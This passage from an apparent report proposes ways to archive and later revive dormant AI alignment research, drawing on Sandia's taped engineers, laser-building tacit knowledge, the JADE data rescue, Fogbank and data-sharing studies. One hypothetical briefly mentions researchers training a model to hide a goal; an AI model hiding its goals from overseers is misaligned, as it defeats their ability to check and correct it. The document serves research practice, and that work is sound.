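Nobody appears to have measured how long it takes to write such records for an alignment agenda. The debate agenda gives a rough idea of how many entries to expect, since AISI lists ten subproblems for it and Barnes and Christiano list ten smaller difficulties. The hours below are guesses for an agenda of about that size, with three major failures, if the researchers write the entries before they leave.

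| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| 10 open problems, at 3 hours each | 30 |
| 3 major failures, at 8 hours each | 24 |
| 10 smaller failures, at 1 hour each | 10 |
| An overview that ranks the entries | 6 |
| An outside reader's check, and corrections | 10 |
| **Total** | **80** |

This is about two weeks of work for one person. Major failures take longest because the authors have to find the original numbers and agree on the possible causes. Researchers who kept a log of abandoned approaches during the project would need less time. The outside reader should be someone who knows the field but not the agenda, since the authors won't notice what they have left out. The authors may find some of what is still missing easier to explain aloud than to write down.

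If the team has only one week, it should write the failure entries and the overview, which together take an estimated 40 hours. Newcomers can work out many of the open problems from the published papers, but they can learn about the team's unpublished failed approaches only from the failure entries.

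## Recorded explanations from the original researchers

In a conversation, somebody can ask the researchers about things they left out of their papers and written records.

A paper usually presents its method as the natural choice, but if asked, the researchers might say that a more promising method kept running out of memory on their GPUs. Newcomers whose GPUs have more memory would then know to try that method first. Researchers may also privately doubt a finding that rests on one training run or a hastily assembled test set, but few papers rank their results by how much the researchers trust them.

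Researchers find it harder to explain how they notice that an experiment has gone wrong. Someone who has trained a hundred reward models may suspect swapped labels after a glance at the start of a training curve. They might not be able to list the signs, but they can point one out when it is on the screen. The recordings should therefore show researchers working as well as answering questions.

### How to make the recordings

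The team can find topics by searching the written record for entries that explain too little, such as a failure with three possible causes and no view on which is most likely. About ten topics are enough. The researchers should see the list a few days before the recording so they can look through their old notes.

A newcomer who knows the field but not the agenda should ask most of the questions. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons and energy research lab, once held a three-day workshop where nuclear waste experts gave prepared talks. According to Sandia's *Retaining knowledge of nuclear waste management*, the organiser thought the experts' answers to audience questions were the most valuable part.

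But newcomers can't ask about something they have never heard of. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes laser scientists who answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so the visitors missed details they hadn't realized were important. Those scientists were protecting their lead, but researchers can also leave things out by accident. A former colleague in the room can raise what the newcomer misses. The team should also sit down together at least once. In Route Fifty's *Kansas City nuclear facility captures expert know-how* (2004), an engineer at the nuclear weapons plant said that two or three experts on one process were sometimes unsure what the others were doing.

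Next, the team records a piece of real work. In the reward-learning study from the section on replication packages, the newcomer could secretly swap the labels on a tenth of the 20,000 comparisons and ask one of the researchers to find out why the model got worse. The researcher shares their screen and says aloud what they are checking. Their stated reasons may be partly invented afterwards, but the recording shows which plots they opened and in what order. For a mathematical agenda, the team can record the researcher working on an open problem at a whiteboard for an hour, including failed attempts.

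Software can transcribe the recordings cheaply, but a researcher has to correct the technical terms and formulas. Somebody then divides the recordings into five-to-ten-minute clips, titles each one with the question it answers, and links it to the relevant code or failure entry.

Finally, a newcomer tries a small task using only the archive, such as repeating the length test on a different reward model. Ideally this is not the newcomer who asked the questions, because that person has already heard things that were not recorded. The newcomer notes wherever they get stuck, and the researchers record one more session to fill those gaps.

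### Sandia's taped weapons engineers

The largest test of this kind of archive began in the 1990s, when Sandia expected no new weapon designs and its experienced designers were retiring. In its first two years, the Knowledge Preservation Project videotaped about 350 hours of interviews with about 50 weapons engineers, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Innovative Data Retrieval Technology Helps Labs Preserve Weapons Technology Knowledge*. Keith Johnstone, a weapons engineer, usually questioned one specialist with one or two colleagues present. Sessions lasted two hours, and some people were interviewed for up to 20 hours in total. Johnstone wanted to know why the engineers had done things as they did, and what might have worked with better technology. Like an insurance funder, he hoped that ideas an earlier generation had to discard would one day become usable.

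By 1998 Sandia had more than 870 tapes of 132 discussions. The project leader put the cost so far at about $4.5 million, or $34,000 a discussion, according to an audit by the U.S. Department of Energy (1998). Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, had taped about 24 panels for about $400,000. Officials at the Pantex weapons plant decided that video added nothing useful and went back to writing up their interviews on paper.

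Sandia's tapes were hard to search. The project's early search program looked up a keyword in the transcripts and jumped to that moment in the video. But an in-house video system called ELVIS had many bugs, according to Route Fifty's *Application makes video library manageable with keywords* (2000). Datamation reported that Sandia spent several hundred thousand dollars on a disappointing system of its own before buying a commercial one for about $125,000. Dozens of employees were using the new system at the time.

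That use doesn't seem to have lasted. McMahon (2019), in *Knowledge Management and Preservation in Selected Long-Term Activities*, says that more than 1,500 hours of video sat on Sandia's servers "available but unused" for over a decade. In 2012, retirees began watching the tapes and picking out short clips, which Sandia put on an internal site modelled on YouTube.

Sandia had keyword search long before 2012, so poor search software can't be the whole explanation. Keyword search only helps people who know what to look for, and an engineer with a problem may not know that a colleague solved it 30 years earlier under another name. Language models can now search transcripts by meaning, which should help, but someone still has to think to search.

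Sandia National Laboratories was able to find retirees to choose the clips for one project. In another, staff interviewed people who had worked on its nuclear tests but couldn't edit the footage until ten years later. About 40% of those interviewed have since died, according to Sandia's *Cold War Warriors*. An alignment team should index its recordings before it disbands, while the speakers can still correct mistakes.

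### Sandia's nuclear-waste sessions

Sandia's nuclear-waste programme began a similar effort in 2019 by asking staff how they liked to learn. It held a workshop, as well as four-hour sessions in which an expert introduced a difficult topic and then took questions from 15 to 20 employees. The archive has the recordings, searchable transcripts, the experts' slides and links to the documents they mentioned.

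The programme's 180 employees visited the archive about 2,000 times a month, or about 11 times each. This is far better than a decade of disuse, but visits don't show that anyone learned anything. Some people may have come back because they couldn't find what they needed. The employees were also working on the subject every day and could ask a colleague about anything unclear. A dormant agenda has no such staff, so its archive will have few visitors, however good it is.

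The time newcomers need to become useful would be a better measure. In Sandia Lab News' *Stopping the brain drain*, the engineer Henry Duong says he has seen that time drop from three years to as little as six months. But that is one person's recollection, and he was describing regular meetings with a mentor. It is stronger evidence for paying to keep a team active than for making recordings.

### The case that recording is not enough

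In 1971 Collins began interviewing researchers at the British laboratories that had built, or were building, a new kind of gas laser called the TEA laser. He found seven such laboratories, and later visited five more in North America. Nobody he spoke to had made the laser work from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Two people described failing to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser himself.

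This was partly due to rivalry, since researchers wrote the early articles to claim priority and held details back. But even laboratories that hid nothing didn't fully understand their own lasers. One passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice found the electrodes impossible to make. Two others succeeded completely, one by filing the electrodes roughly from templates and the other by using lengths of aluminium banister rail. An interview with the laboratory that supplied the equations would have preserved its mistaken belief about precision.

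Filming the work can also record details that nobody thought important enough to explain, but someone still has to notice them. A scientist from the laboratory that invented the laser saw that another group's version worked because of a property of its transformer that people had thought insignificant. He said he could see this only because of his previous experience.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if weapons design stopped and the designers had no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. Building them again would partly require reinventing them.

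A version in MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines* includes much of their evidence. American designers used programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave, but relied on judgement about which parts of a program to trust. One designer tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and gave up because it was "too dynamic". The designers estimated that a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. The Soviet Union had a detailed diagram and description of an American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project took. The head of the Soviet design team said his people had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

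Gaps in the documents explain only part of the four years, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Some of the designers' testimony was also part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress their own judgement. Other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, mostly without much personal contact with an earlier programme. People can therefore recreate tacit knowledge, but the work adds to what an insurance funder would pay to revive an agenda.

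According to Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Western physicists took 20 years to repeat a Moscow group's measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating, partly because they lacked the group's tacit knowledge.

None of these studies tested recordings. The laser builders had articles and reports, and the Soviet team had a diagram and a description. A film of an expert at work might have helped them more than these documents did, but nobody appears to have compared the two.

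### Mathematical work and work on models

Collins chose experimental physicists because much of their skill is visible in their equipment, and he warned that they suited his argument unusually well. He thought the argument applied to theorists too, but didn't know how to study them directly.

Mathematical agendas probably lose less when their researchers leave. Newcomers can check a written proof line by line, as they did with the 2025 debate preprint, while the laser builders could not tell from an article whether it left something out. But checking a proof doesn't show newcomers which theorem to try next, so for these agendas the whiteboard session is probably more useful than an interview about finished results.

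When the code or weights from work that trains and probes models are gone, newcomers are in much the same position as the laser builders, who each had to make the equipment again from a description. Newcomers with a complete replication package and the original weights already have the equipment. Weapons plants never had this advantage. Their batches of material varied and their documents were never exact enough, a problem that came back years later with a warhead material called Fogbank.

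Judgement about what to trust is harder to copy in both fields. The weapons designers knew of programs that gave the right answer for reasons nobody understood. Similarly, a probe can seem to detect deception when it is picking up an accidental pattern in the test data, and an experienced researcher may suspect this when its score looks too good. Newcomers to alignment can learn some of this suspicion faster than a weapons designer could, because they can train a small model, break it on purpose and see the effect the same day. They can't practise judging whether a result will hold for far more capable systems, because those systems don't exist yet.

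### Existing interviews and talks

Alignment researchers already record many conversations. Daniel Filan interviews them at length about their technical work on the podcast AXRP and publishes transcripts. His guests have included Beth Barnes and Geoffrey Irving, who each discussed debate. Neel Nanda has posted videos of himself doing interpretability research in real time, which is close to the work session described above. Many workshops also put their talks online.

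These are good introductions, and a team should link to any that cover its agenda, but they have gaps as archives. The guests speak in public, usually about work they hope to continue, so they have little reason to list the results they distrust. The host wants to make the ideas clear to a wide audience and is unlikely to ask which commit produced a figure. A talk is mostly prepared remarks, the part that Sandia's organiser found less valuable. Nobody appears to have checked whether newcomers could do a piece of research guided only by these recordings.

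### Retainers

A retainer is a small payment that keeps an original researcher available for questions. In Collins's example of what one call can do, scientists at an American university were following an article on the laser that included scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. They still phoned the authors first to check the tolerances, and after the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

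Unpaid help tends to run out. The British laboratory that had helped most of the others became harder to reach as enquiries increased, and one of the laser's inventors said that requests for lectures and conference appearances had halted his development programme for a year. A retainer should pay for the researcher's time and cap it at perhaps ten hours a year.

A retainer could run for a decade, but it will probably stop being useful after two or three years. This is a guess, since nobody appears to have measured how fast former researchers forget the details. They may also lose interest or join an AI company that forbids paid outside work. If the favoured approaches fail eight years later, the researcher may remember little more than the archive contains.

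A retainer therefore supplements the recordings but cannot replace them. It is most useful in the first year, while newcomers are trying tasks from the archive. Each answer should go into the archive so that it remains available after the contract ends.

### Hours and cost

The estimates below are guesses. They assume an agenda with two original researchers, who record six two-hour interviews together and then one three-hour work session each. The newcomers' hours include the indexing.

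| Task | Researchers' hours | Newcomers' hours |
|---|---|---|
| Choose topics and prepare questions | 4 | 8 |
| Record six interviews | 24 | 12 |
| Record two work sessions | 6 | 6 |
| Correct the transcripts, choose and index clips | 6 | 24 |
| Try a task from the archive | 2 | 24 |
| Record and index a session on the gaps | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **46** | **78** |

At an assumed $100 an hour, the 124 hours cost $12,400. A microphone, transcription and GPU time add a few hundred dollars. Keeping both researchers on retainer for two years, at $200 an hour for ten hours each per year, would add $8,000.

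At the price Los Alamos paid per panel in the 1990s, the first eight sessions alone would cost more than $130,000. An alignment team doesn't need a film crew or classified network, and software now does most of the transcription, so its costs should be much lower. But the audit doesn't break down what Los Alamos spent, so a funder should treat $12,400 as the low end of the range.

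## What particle physics and weapons programmes paid to recover old work

In the 1990s, particle physicists rescued the data and software of JADE, an experiment that had ended a decade earlier. By 2014 they had spent less than €1 million on recovering and using both. In the 2000s, the US government had to restart production of Fogbank, a secret material in nuclear warheads, and overspent by $69 million, only partly because of missing knowledge.

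### How JADE's data survived

JADE was a detector at PETRA, an electron-positron collider at the DESY laboratory in Hamburg. It ran from 1979 to 1986, and the physicists who built it helped discover the gluon, the particle that carries the force between quarks. They published their last results around 1991. Bethke and Wagner (2022), in *The JADE Experiment at the PETRA e+e− collider*, say the collaboration had no plan for keeping its data after that.

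JADE's data filled about 6,500 magnetic tapes. DESY's computer centre deleted unused archived files if their owners didn't answer its warnings, and by 1990 most of JADE's simulated data had disappeared. In the winter of 1991–92, the centre needed room for data from a new collider, so staff removed the remaining tapes from the catalogue and packed them into 23 aluminium boxes that only a forklift could move. By 1995 DESY wanted the space the boxes took up, and in 1996 it decided to retire its IBM mainframe, which would have made the tapes useless.

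Jan Olsson, a JADE member who still worked at DESY, organised a rescue of the experiment's data. By the summer of 1997, the processed data was on 600 smaller cartridges, with a second copy in a colleague's office. The rescuers left out the raw data. The saved data now fits on a memory stick that costs less than €20.

To convert the data into a format that any computer could read, the rescuers needed the source code of an old library called BOS4. DESY had promised not to delete certain "holy" files, including BOS4, but the code was no longer there. The rescuers eventually tracked it down, but none of the mainframe's compilers would accept it.

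The luminosity files were also missing. They recorded how many collisions to expect from each run, and without them physicists could not use a count of events to measure how likely a process is. A worldwide search among JADE members found nothing until Olsson came across a printout on green recycled paper, which was too faint to scan. Somebody typed in the numbers, and a checksum routine from the old software caught five typing errors. Nobody found the program that simulated JADE's muon detector.

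### Porting the software

*JADE resurrection* (Kluth, 2014) describes the code as a mixture of old Fortran dialects with no version control, no standard tests and six-character variable names. The code also relied on DESYLIB, a DESY library that no longer existed. The team had to imitate its functions with new code and a library from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

The choice of computer could have caused a much worse problem. Computers store the bytes of a number in one of two orders. JADE's programmers had saved memory by packing several values into one number, some as small as a single bit, so a machine that used the other order would have scrambled the values. IBM's newer workstations used the same order as the old mainframe, and their compiler accepted JADE's non-standard Fortran. Kluth calls it "pure luck" that DESY had bought IBM mainframes.

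The port took a postdoc and a doctoral student about a year, with advice from Olsson, who had been one of JADE's software experts. They checked it by comparing simulated events from the old and new versions. The software was working again by 1999, but only on IBM workstations, which later became hard to find. Starting in 2015, Andrii Verbytskyi at the Max Planck Institute for Physics in Munich ported it to Linux.

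Sources disagree about how long the JADE recovery took. Bethke and Wagner date the software work from 1996 or 1997 to 1999. Diaconu and Schwickerath, in *Data preservation in High Energy Physics*, put the data recovery at about eight years but don't say what that period includes. The difference hardly mattered because nobody was waiting for JADE's results.

### What the money bought

According to Kluth, the project had used about 12 person-years by 2014. Staff and travel cost about €850,000, and hardware less than €100,000. These totals include maintenance and the new physics research, so the recovery alone cost much less. If the port took two person-years at the project's average cost, it came to about €140,000.

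By 2013, the physicists had produced three doctoral theses and ten journal papers from the revived data. The main subject was the strong coupling, which measures how strongly quarks and gluons interact. Theory predicts that it falls as energy rises, and JADE had recorded collisions at energies where the fall should be easy to see. No other experiment had comparable results at those energies.

Bethke (2010), in *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics*, gives the best value of the strong coupling from when PETRA was running as 0.14 ± 0.02. The new analysis of JADE's data gave 0.1172, with an experimental uncertainty of 0.0020 and a theoretical uncertainty of 0.0046, or about 0.005 combined. The relative uncertainty fell from about 14% to about 4%, though the improvement looks slightly larger than it was because the two values are for different energies. Kluth adds that a JADE analysis was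 cited for the 2004 Nobel Prize in physics, which honoured the theorists who had predicted that the coupling weakens as energy rises.

This improvement came from work that others did after JADE closed. Theorists had made more exact calculations, and physicists at LEP, a later collider at CERN, had tuned better simulations. The JADE team could use this work only because it had revived the software that simulated the detector, which it needed to work out what the detector would have recorded from the new simulated collisions.

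Bethke wrote in 2010, more than a decade after the port revived the software, that the code and data were so complex that analysing them still required people who knew the experiment.

### Four levels of preservation

The near loss of JADE's data helped persuade physicists to set up a study group in 2009, which became the Data Preservation in High Energy Physics (DPHEP) collaboration. DPHEP defines four levels of preservation, each including the ones before it. The last column below is only a loose analogy.

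| Level | What physicists keep | What it allows | Equivalent for an alignment study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extra documentation, such as the numbers behind a graph | A better understanding of published results | Numbers behind the figures, and notes on method |
| 2 | Data in a simplified format | Teaching and simple analyses | The models' answers in a plain table |
| 3 | Analysis software and the data it reads | New analyses of processed data | Final weights and the code for testing them |
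| 4 | Raw data, and the software that processes it and simulates the detector | Reprocessing and new simulations | Base model, training data and training code |

The levels are less strict than they look. *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics* (Basaglia, Bellis and colleagues, 2023) places JADE at level 4, although its rescuers had dropped the raw data and never found the muon simulation.

After DESY's HERA collider closed in 2007, two of its experiments, ZEUS and H1, took different approaches to preserving their data. ZEUS saved its events in simple files that standard physics software can read, which falls somewhere between levels 3 and 4. This analysis format has needed almost no software maintenance since 2006. H1 chose level 4 and has had to move all its software to new systems several times. One reason for the latest overhaul was that young physicists didn't want to learn the old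 version of the programming language. This is a reason for alignment teams to save weights and outputs in common formats, even if they also archive the full training code.

### Testing the cost and output estimates

Diaconu and Schwickerath estimate that a preservation system typically costs about 0.1% of an experiment's budget, and that about 20% of an experiment's scientific output appears after it stops taking data. Together, the figures suggest that preservation is very good value for experiments, but neither carries over well to alignment.

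The 20% includes papers by collaborations that were still funded and fully staffed. Basaglia and colleagues count 163 papers from H1 while it was taking data, 54 more while its funding lasted, and at least 17 since then. So 30% of H1's papers came after data taking, but only about 7% after the funding ended. Even then, H1 was far from dormant, since every paper had at least 130 authors.

ZEUS made a more useful estimate because it tried to work out what would have happened without preservation. The collaboration expects about 10% of its papers to eventually come from preserved data, and thinks 80–90% of those would not have been written otherwise. These figures are its own judgement and partly a forecast.

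The 0.1% is also uncertain. Basaglia and colleagues put a typical project at around ten person-years, compared with a few thousand for the whole experiment. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, that is 0.3%, or less once construction costs are included. ZEUS put its own extra investment at under 1%, and Bethke, writing before most of these projects had run for long, expected a few per cent. The ten person-years cover only direct support from the laboratory that hosts the data and exclude the volunteers who do most of the long-term work.

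The successes are also a small and probably unusual sample. Arbey, Boyd and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics* that only a few per cent of experiments take part in preservation work, and say the legacy of complex experiments is "in general lost". The experiments that do take part tend to be large, with unique data and a major laboratory behind them. Even from the LEP experiments, Diaconu and Schwickerath report, very little original analysis code survives, although researchers would now find it useful. Students and small groups often wrote this code and kept it in private storage, where it was lost after they left. Most alignment code starts out similarly, written by students or small groups and stored privately.

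A percentage of a huge budget is also a poor guide for a small grant. Two alignment researchers working for three years put in about 11,000 hours, and 0.1% of that is 11 hours, but the replication package in the earlier example alone took an estimated 30 hours. A funder who instead copied the physicists' ten person-years would spend more on preserving the agenda than on the original six person-years of research.

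### Fogbank

Fogbank is a material in the W76, a warhead carried by US Navy submarines. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life, for which it needed more Fogbank. By then the factory no longer existed, apart from a pilot plant that could make small quantities. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in an audit, *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), that NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left.

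NNSA recognized the risk from the start and planned to build a new factory early enough to allow two years of practice, use the pilot plant to relearn the process in the meantime, and develop a substitute in case that failed. But the factory opened about a year late, after an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over safety rules. The pilot plant ran out of money in 2003 because other warheads had priority, and it did less work than planned after its funding returned. NNSA dropped the substitute early on, partly because the Navy preferred Fogbank, which had a record in nuclear tests, and partly because NNSA was confident that it could make Fogbank again. An internal review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

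In March 2007, NNSA found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. It made the material an emergency priority but could not fix the process in time, which delayed the first refurbished warhead from September 2007 to September 2008.

The $69 million is often presented as the price of forgetting. Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, for example, says NNSA rediscovered a workable process after spending that sum. GAO's breakdown is different:

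- $22 million to solve the production problems
- $23 million to develop the substitute, which NNSA had taken up again in 2007
- $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited

Only the first item was spent on getting Fogbank right, and missing knowledge was only part of the reason for it. GAO points out that the factory's one-year delay almost exactly matches the warhead's. With the full two years of practice, NNSA might have found the fault before anyone was waiting. But the $69 million is only the overspend, so it leaves out the planned cost of the new factory and of relearning the process.

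NNSA rejected GAO's account. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it denied having forgotten the recipe and said that any new factory for such a complex material would have had similar difficulties, but accepted that losing experienced staff had made the job harder. NNSA had an obvious reason to play down its mistakes, but others had reasons to exaggerate the loss. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, people used the Fogbank problem to argue for building new warheads instead of refurbishing old ones.

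### The missing impurity

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* cites a 2009 article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's own journal on the effort to remake Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads. By that account, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) reconstructed the process from historical records and got a purer material than before. The warheads turned out to need the old impurity, so NNSA had to change the process to put it back.

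This fits GAO's account, which mentions unspecified problems with the final batches. It also makes NNSA's denial easier to understand, because an organisation can have the recipe and still not know why it works. But Los Alamos belongs to the weapons programme, and outsiders can't check the chemistry because the material is secret.

TWZ's account leaves open whether the original workers knew that the impurity mattered. If they did, better records would have prevented the problem. If they didn't, they could not have written it down or mentioned it in an interview, even one as long as Sandia's.

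Either way, an archive might have helped if it had included samples of the original material. Written records would omit an impurity that nobody had noticed, but a sample would still contain it, and later chemists could compare the sample with their own product. Samples of the raw ingredients would be better still, since they might show where the impurity came from.

### How the two recoveries compare with alignment

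| | JADE | Fogbank |
|---|---|---|
| What survived | Processed data, most of the source code, a printout and a software expert | A few records, a pilot plant and old warheads containing the material |
| What was missing | A DESY library, the muon simulation and most of the old simulated data | The factory, almost all the experienced staff and an understanding of the impurity |
| Time to recover | About three years for the software, or eight for the data by another count | About eight years, including a new factory |
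| Cost | Less than €1 million by 2014, including new research | $69 million over budget, of which $22 million went on production problems |

The amounts are a poor measure of what good archiving saves, because they include work that would have been needed anyway. A warhead factory would cost more than a software port even if every record had survived, and JADE's software would have needed porting however well its members had archived it. Nobody has separated the cost of JADE's missing files from the cost of the rest of the work.

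An alignment agenda with its original code, data and weights resembles JADE. One remaining expert can contribute a lot to a recovery. At JADE, Olsson helped save the data, found the printout and advised on the port. But JADE's physicists had two advantages that newcomers to a dormant agenda may lack. Their field had stayed active, so new people arrived with most of the necessary training. The laws that govern electron collisions also had not changed since 1979, whereas a finding about a 2023 language model may not hold for later models.

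An agenda that survives only as a description is closer to Fogbank. Suppose a team trained a model to hide a goal, on examples that happened to contain many duplicates and formatting errors. Newcomers who rebuilt the dataset from the paper would probably produce a cleaner one. If the errors had helped the model learn to hide its goal, the new model might not do so, and the paper would not explain why. The original dataset would let them find the difference.

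An insurance funder would also face a deadline, as NNSA did with Fogbank. With a customer waiting, NNSA spent slightly more on keeping the assembly plant ready than on fixing the material.

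## Grant conditions, revival tests and long-term custody

DESY lost source code that JADE's rescuers needed, despite having promised not to delete it. A research team's promise is even weaker, because the people who made it will have moved on to other work. An insurance funder should therefore collect and check the archive before the grant ends, then hand it to an organisation whose job is to keep it.

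### What promises to share are worth

Many journals make authors state whether they will share their data. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak's *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* tested such statements in articles that 333 medical and biological journals published in January 2019. In 1,792 articles, the authors had said they were willing to share. When asked, only 254 replied and 122 (6.8%) sent their data, which the study describes as no better than the rate for authors who make no such statement. The Publication Plan's *The reality of data sharing behaviour* (2022) lists some of the reasons: some authors had never obtained consent to share the data, some had misplaced it, and others had left the project or institution. The last reason applies to everyone who worked on a dormant agenda.

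*Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* also found that requiring a data-sharing statement made no difference. The researchers obtained data from two of 65 trials published before medical journal editors adopted the requirement, and from two of 65 published afterwards. Five of the later trials offered data on request, but nobody answered the requests.

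A promise to share data may be impossible to enforce. *Promised Data Unavailable?*, on metaresearch.nl, describes researchers who waited almost six months for promised data and then wrote to the journal, *JAMA Psychiatry*. Its staff replied that they could do nothing because the journal encourages data sharing but does not require it.

In *The availability of research data declines rapidly with article age*, Vines, Albert and colleagues (2013) requested the data behind 516 biology papers that were 2 to 22 years old. They received it for 29% of the papers from 2011 but only one of the 26 from 1991. Researchers contacted about old papers were as likely to reply as those contacted about new ones, provided the email address worked, but more of them had lost the data or had it on disks they could no longer read.

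When authors said what had happened to their data, the odds that it still existed fell by 17% for each year of the paper's age. If a dataset starts with a 90% chance of existing, the odds are 9 to 1. Ten years later they are 9 × 0.83¹⁰, or about 1.4 to 1, a 58% chance.

These studies cover medicine and biology, where patients' privacy is often an obstacle to sharing. A funder with an urgent reason might also get more replies. Software research is closer to alignment and does only slightly better. *Requirements Quality Research Artifacts* (2024) estimates that researchers in one branch of the field made 24.6% of their datasets and tools available on publication in the late 1990s, and 29.2% in 2019.

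### Checking the files first

In 2004, the American Economic Association, which publishes several leading economics journals, began requiring authors to post their data and code. More authors did so, but the files often failed to work. *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification* (Vilhuber, Son and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which at least half of the posted economics packages did not fully reproduce the published results.

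In 2019 the AEA started checking packages before giving papers final acceptance. A student reads the instructions, looks for missing data and code, runs the programs and writes a report. A more experienced student and the association's data editor review the report before the authors see it. Most reports call for improvements, usually small ones, and the median time to full acceptance is four to six weeks. The Econometric Society's *Prepare and submit your replication package* puts its check at the same stage, when authors have a strong reason to cooperate.

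A student typically has a case for 10 to 14 days and works at most ten hours a week in term, which suggests up to 20 hours per report. At the 2021 wage of $13.45 an hour, each report would cost at most about $270, excluding supervision and computing. According to the AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA data editing*, the students and their supervisors have produced 4,470 reports on 2,791 manuscripts, an average of 1.6 per manuscript, so a funder should budget for two rounds.

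The best recent evidence on sharing requirements comes from *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, 2026). Independent teams reproduced 85% of results in a sample of 110 papers from 12 journals that require sharing. Most of these journals also have a data editor. The share of their papers with a replication package rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021–2023. Where a journal appointed a data editor, much of its improvement came within a year.

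This doesn't prove that data editors caused the improvement, since there was no control group and attitudes to sharing were changing anyway. The 85% is also probably an upper limit, because the sample favoured papers with public data and the teams fixed missing software before counting a failure. Economists mostly run statistics on desktop computers, so checking an alignment study that needs GPUs would cost more. Still, requiring files and having someone open them seems to work far better than requiring a statement.

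### Terms for a grant

A funder can use money in the way the AEA uses publication, by making the last payment depend on the archive.

The contract should require a first deposit within about six months and further deposits with each paper. Early deposits reveal problems that nobody can fix at the end of the project. For example, the team may be unable to archive people's judgements of a model's answers if those people never agreed to let others see them. The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* requires authors to declare any limits on sharing when they submit a paper. A funder should ask for the same declaration before the team collects any data.

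Researchers may worry that if they deposit their work early, others will use it to publish first. *Codifying Collegiality* describes how the US National Institutes of Health handled this problem in genetics. Researchers had to deposit their data, which became available immediately, but for 12 months only they and their collaborators could publish work based on it. A simpler option for an alignment funder could be to let the custodian keep deposits closed for a year.

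One named person should be responsible for the archive, and the team should name a replacement if that person leaves. The funder also needs contact details that don't depend on that person's employer. Vines and colleagues found an apparently working email address for only 74% of the papers they studied, even after searching online.

There is no good evidence on how much money to hold back. Ten per cent of the grant is a reasonable guess, since a team is unlikely to give up $40,000 of a $400,000 grant to avoid a few weeks' work. But a small nonprofit can't leave salaries unpaid until the withheld money arrives, so the funder should pay salaries on time and make the 10% a completion fee. If the grantee is a university, the fee should go to the team's own research account, because researchers may not notice a payment missing from the university's general funds.

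The contract should also specify what the archive must contain to pass. The AEA Data Editor's deposit checklist is a useful model because most of its items are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the instructions list the computing requirements and whether the code covers every step from the raw data. If the funder doesn't respond within six weeks, the team should get its money.

Archiving needs its own budget line to cover the researchers' hours, the testers' fees and several years of storage. Otherwise, the team has to take the time from its research.

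### The burden on small teams

That loss of research time is the main objection to these terms. Seibold (2023), in a talk on economics journals, pointed out that replication packages take authors a lot of time, which is a particular burden for junior researchers, and that journals need large teams to check them. A two-person alignment team has no research assistants to do the work, and its members are also looking for jobs in its last months.

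A budget line for archiving doesn't give the team more time before a deadline, so the funder should also ask for less. The team could prepare a full package only for its last main result and the experiments behind it, and deposit everything else as it is. The custodian could send someone for a week to sort files and write the index. For grants under about $50,000, the funder could drop the completion fee and ask only for the raw files and a short list of failed approaches.

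Checking also costs money. The AEA's system relies on tuition waivers and computing time from Cornell University, and its data editor expects budget cuts. At the AEA's pace, a funder with five grants ending each year would need about 200 hours for two rounds of package checks, so it could hire students directly.

### How to run a revival test

Package checks cover only the first requirement for revival, and Vilhuber and colleagues note that a package can reproduce a wrong result. In a revival test, outsiders try to restart the work from the archive, which tests the parts that package checks miss. Nobody appears to have run one on an alignment agenda, so the details below are suggestions.

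To test whether an agenda can be revived, the funder hires two competent newcomers who have never worked with the original team and has them work separately. If both get stuck at the same point, the problem is probably in the archive, but if only one does, the cause may be that person's skills. The funder pays them the same whatever they find.

In a revival test, the testers get the archive, a fixed budget for GPU time, general software manuals and any widely available AI tools. They may not contact the original team or read later work on the agenda. An examiner who knows the field keeps the expected results and a sealed set of model answers, which the original team wrote beforehand. Testers can ask the examiner for a hint, but each hint is recorded as a fault in the archive.

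**The tasks and the time limit.** Each tester has 40 hours:

| Task | Hours | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the last main result | 16 | Result falls within the team's tolerance, with no hints | Result falls within the tolerance after a hint |
| Explain three failed approaches | 8 | Gives the likely causes and says how certain they are | Says what happened but not why |
| Extend the work slightly | 12 | Applies the method to a new case and interprets the result | Gets a result but can't tell whether it is plausible |
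| Choose the next problem | 4 | Gives a sound reason for the choice and a first step | Copies the top problem from the team's list |

In the reward-learning example, a tester would have to get a result within the team's range without having seen that range, then repeat the length test on a different reward model. For a mathematical agenda, the tester would first have to reconstruct and explain the main proof.

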